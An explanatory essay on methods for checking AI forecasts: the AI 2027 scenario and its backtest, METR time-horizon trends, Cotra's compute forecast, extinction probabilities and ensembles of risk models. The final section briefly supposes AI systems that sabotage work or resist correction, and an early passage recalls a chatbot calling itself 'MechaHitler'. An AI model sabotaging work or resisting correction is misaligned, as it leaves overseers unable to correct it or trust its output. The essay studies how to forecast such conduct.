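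None of these numbers concerns what an AI would try to do. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong complained that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned (has the aims its developers intended) until something goes badly wrong. The scenario did include one prediction about conduct, that chatbots in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users provoked them. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler", partly at users' prompting, and the post reached no verdict on whether that counted against the prediction.

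An uneventful 2027 would not clearly refute the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and he considered 2027 only the single most likely year. However, the forecasters have given numbers for the end of 2026, including a time horizon of about three working weeks at 80% success.

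### Forecasters who expected too little

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025. About half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, so this was not a sceptical group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
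|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

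The mathematics forecast is less impressive than it looks, because o3, a new OpenAI model, had raised the score to 24% around the time of the survey. The revenue forecast was the furthest off. The $4.7 billion figure was out of date, but even tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would have given only about $19 billion. The forecasters also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and similar risks to "high", which it did.

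People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted a year of AI test scores about as accurately as people who expected them later, so the scores did little to show which group was right about the long run. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Mechanize's Ege Erdil disagree by decades about when AI will match people, partly because they disagree about what the tests measure. Someone can predict every score correctly and still be wrong about what a system with those scores can do at work.

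The Forecasting Research Institute has found larger errors. In its 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records on other questions expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while AI experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent test results suggest the median expert on its current panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

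Some enthusiasts, by contrast, overestimated progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts checked against events, includes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and marks it mostly false. It also includes a forecast that gave one of OpenAI's models a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. No OpenAI model solved any of these famous open problems in mathematics in 2025.

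### Correcting an old forecast for its inputs

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that AI able to match people in all areas would probably arrive in the 2050s. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take and how fast the available computation would grow. Her method resembles a climate projection in that someone can later replace the assumed growth with the measured growth, as Hausfather and colleagues did with forcing.

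Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes John Crox's check of Cotra's forecast against data from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective computation, which counts both more computing and more efficient methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, which over five years is a 140,000-fold increase instead of a 600-fold one. Most of the error was in efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%. Cotra had based her efficiency figure mainly on one paper about image recognition, and had said she had studied this input least.

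If the gap to be closed is a factor of a trillion, the error changes the forecast by about ten years. The gap takes about 22 years to close at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 at 10.7-fold. Crox reran a later version of the forecast, by Tom Davidson, with the measured inputs, and the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Hausfather's team could compare the corrected climate projections with observed temperatures. Crox's corrected date has not arrived, so Astral Codex Ten can compare it only with current opinion, which it matches. The correction is also less independent of the predicted outcome than it is for climate. Scientists measure carbon dioxide separately from temperature, but researchers estimate efficiency gains from how well AI systems perform, which is close to what the forecast predicted.

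### The backtest of AI 2027

A backtest checks a forecasting method against past data, as a hindcast does for a climate model. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal tried one on the model behind AI 2027's dates. The model estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. In the simpler of its two versions, AI reaches that level when its time horizon passes a chosen length. Lifland put that length at ten years, and another forecaster put it at a month and a half.

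The authors gave about a 40% chance to a curve on which every doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, then all the doublings together take:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

An infinite number of doublings fits into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite before 2030 whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035.

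The model also assumed that AI speeds up its own development. Applied to past years, this assumption implied that progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, though one of the forecasters had put the gain from AI tools at only 3 to 30%. With that acceleration included, titotal found that the central curve with shrinking doubling times did not match METR's earlier measurements at all, and that the other central curve matched them only loosely. Climate modellers, by contrast, are suspected of tuning their models to fit the past.

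Fitting the past would not have settled much either. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal drew six curves through them, each with an argument for trusting some points more than others:

| Story | Superhuman coder, if the threshold is 1.5 months | If it is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's curve, with one forecaster's central values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
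| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run doubling time continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | never | never |

He endorsed none of them. The middle of 2026 has passed, and OpenAI still describes its research system as an intern working under human direction, so the earliest dates were wrong, while the other four stories are still unresolved.

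Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that their published graph did not represent a typical run of the model, and they dropped one of their arguments for assuming that each doubling of task length takes less time than the last. They still defended the assumption, arguing that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. Lifland said that without it, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would still be above 10%. They also thought it reasonable to include influences nobody has data on yet and to adjust the results by judgment. Lifland challenged critics to produce a better model, and later conceded that the changes might move his median significantly.

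In the discussion that followed, Oliver Habryka, who had been involved in the project, said that the authors used the models to check their expectations, not to form them. Kokotajlo thought this understated the models' influence, since he had moved his median to 2028 partly because of the modelling. To the extent that Habryka is right, backtesting the model on 2022 data doesn't test the forecast, because nobody can find out what Kokotajlo would have expected in 2022 if he had held his present views.

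### From 320 minutes to 70 hours or 1,600

A simple trend also leaves room for choice. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 320 minutes at 50% success. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then after two years it will be:

320 minutes × 2^(730 / doubling time in days)

METR's doubling time depends on where the fit begins:

| Measurements used | Doubling time, days | Horizon after two years, hours |
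|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | about 70 |
| Since 2023 | 131 | about 250 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | about 1,600 |

Seventy hours is less than two working weeks, and 1,600 hours is about 40 working weeks. A forecaster who wants a particular answer can nearly always justify the time window that gives it, much as a critic of climate models can start a trend line in the El Niño year of 1998.

New measurements should show which rate is right. A horizon of 320 minutes would reach 16 hours in about ten months at the slow rate and in less than five at the fast rate. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. That favours the fast rate, at least for those few months.

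But METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Unless it builds longer ones, it won't be able to tell which of the three forecasts is most accurate when they differ most. Habryka also pointed out that METR's tasks are well specified and come with ways to check the answer. The horizon could be very different for work that is harder to specify or check, such as graphic design or forecasting.

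### Probabilities of extinction

Forecasters of AI test scores have a record they can check. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of human extinction have no comparable record. They see three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar events, as insurers do with car accidents, or by calculating from a theory. Astronomers can do some of both for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Human extinction caused by AI has no set of similar events to count, which forecasters call a reference class. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution reveal little about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Nobody has a theory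 of AI equivalent to the physics of asteroids, either.

The remaining basis for a forecast is judgment, which people might trust if the forecaster has a good record. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with such records and AI experts spent months trying to persuade one another, but few people changed their minds. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, with the middle half of their answers between 0.25% and 12%. The experienced forecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave answers at or below 1%.

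Narayanan and Kapoor also show why records on ordinary questions can't settle this. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show that the other is better, because giving a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance barely worsens the score. Larger exaggerations would show up sooner. By the same formula, about 5,000 forecasts would expose a forecaster who never went below 12%. Even with enough forecasts, skill at predicting elections might not carry over to superintelligence.

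They accept forecasts of test scores and economic effects, and object only to basing policy on extinction estimates. One reader noticed that they make an uncertain forecast themselves when they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk.

A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied that policymakers will rely on someone's expectations anyway, and that numbers are clearer than words such as "negligible". Numbers also show how opinion changes. In December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine. Two weeks before the invasion they gave 70%, while some commentators were still denying that it would happen.

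In her other example, someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. This person also sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to the overall risk, ten times the original estimate. If this person had said only "very unlikely", nobody could have found the contradiction. Putting numbers on beliefs about extinction can therefore reveal confusion, though consistent numbers may still be wrong. The invasion forecast, unlike this one, could also be checked against events within weeks.

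### Ensembles of AI risk models

A more systematic approach is to break a harm into steps and estimate each one. For cyberattacks, a modeller might estimate how many attackers try, how often they succeed at each stage and how much damage they do, then how much AI changes each figure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such models, mainly for attacks that people carry out with AI's help. The paper proposes building several models with different structures and comparing or averaging the results, as climate scientists do. Modellers could then be more confident where the results agree, and could use disagreements to find the assumptions that matter most. The paper adds that models with different damage estimates can still be useful if they agree on which precaution would prevent most of the damage.

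Parker asks whether the models in a climate ensemble would have disagreed if their shared answer were wrong. The same question applies to AI risk models, which are likely to have much in common. Few experts know both AI and a field such as biological weapons, so the same people may supply the numbers for several models. Jackson and colleagues also suggest reusing components, such as a standard list of the steps in a cyberattack, which makes models easier to compare but less independent. As with climate models, a large ensemble may therefore provide only as much evidence as a few independent models.

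Most current models also treat the steps of an attack as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an AI-assisted attacker has a 50% chance of success at each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. But an AI that is good at one step is often good at the rest. If success at one step guaranteed success at all of them, the figure would be 50%. If every model in an ensemble made this mistake, their estimates would be close together but far too low.

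Some modellers save money by having language models simulate experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks are being assessed. The simulated experts' answers also reflect the models' training data, so ten of them may provide no more independent evidence than one. The machine-learning climate models that Landsberg and colleagues tested had a similar problem, because they were all trained on the same reconstruction of past weather.

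Averaging models also requires deciding how much weight each should get. The workshop paper points to Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by how well they predict. Weather forecasters can calculate these weights because they see every day whether their models were right. But the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and reports of smaller incidents vary widely in the damage they record and often omit whether AI was involved.

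Modellers can still test some parts of a model. In an uplift study, researchers give only some volunteers access to an AI system, then compare how well the two groups do at a task such as a hacking challenge. The result can contradict the model's estimate for that step. Jackson and colleagues also recommend checking how much the final answer moves when an uncertain input changes. This can show that a model is unstable, but one that passes may still be wrong. They accept that a model might be good enough to rank precautions but not to decide whether a system is safe to release, which is the same idea as Parker's adequacy for purpose.

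### What a no-mitigation baseline would be for AI

Climate scientists can project what will happen if nobody cuts emissions, and governments can compare their policies with that baseline. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI forecasts could have such a baseline. Companies would cut few emissions without a reason to, but they try to make AI systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. A forecast of AI risk that assumes no safety work would therefore describe a world that nobody expects, and a forecast that includes it has to specify how much.

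To estimate how much AI adds to cybercrime, a modeller also needs to know how much there would be without AI. Jackson and colleagues note that this baseline will become harder to measure as attackers adopt AI in ways nobody can see. They think the only source may soon be uplift studies, which compare volunteers who have AI with volunteers who don't. But those volunteers complete an assigned task in a limited time, and few of them resemble a well-funded criminal group.

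For capabilities, growth in computing power could partly fill the role that a forcing path fills in climate projections. A forecaster could say what the time horizon will be if training computation triples every year, and what it will be if a treaty or a chip shortage holds it constant. AI 2027 already makes a similar adjustment when it delays its dates for slower growth in computing. Researchers could later enter the actual growth in computation and check whether the forecast holds, although they would also have to measure gains in efficiency, as Cotra's case shows.

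For forecasts of an AI system's conduct, the nearest equivalent to an emissions scenario would be a fixed training recipe. Developers could record the safety methods they use on a certain date and forecast how often the next system will sabotage work or resist correction if they change only its size. If they then improve the methods, as they should, the forecast's condition no longer holds, just as a high-emissions projection's condition fails when countries burn less coal. Climate scientists can then rerun the old model, but AI developers would have to train another system with the old recipe. They could afford to do this with a small system, but it might lack the abilities that make the large one's conduct a worry.
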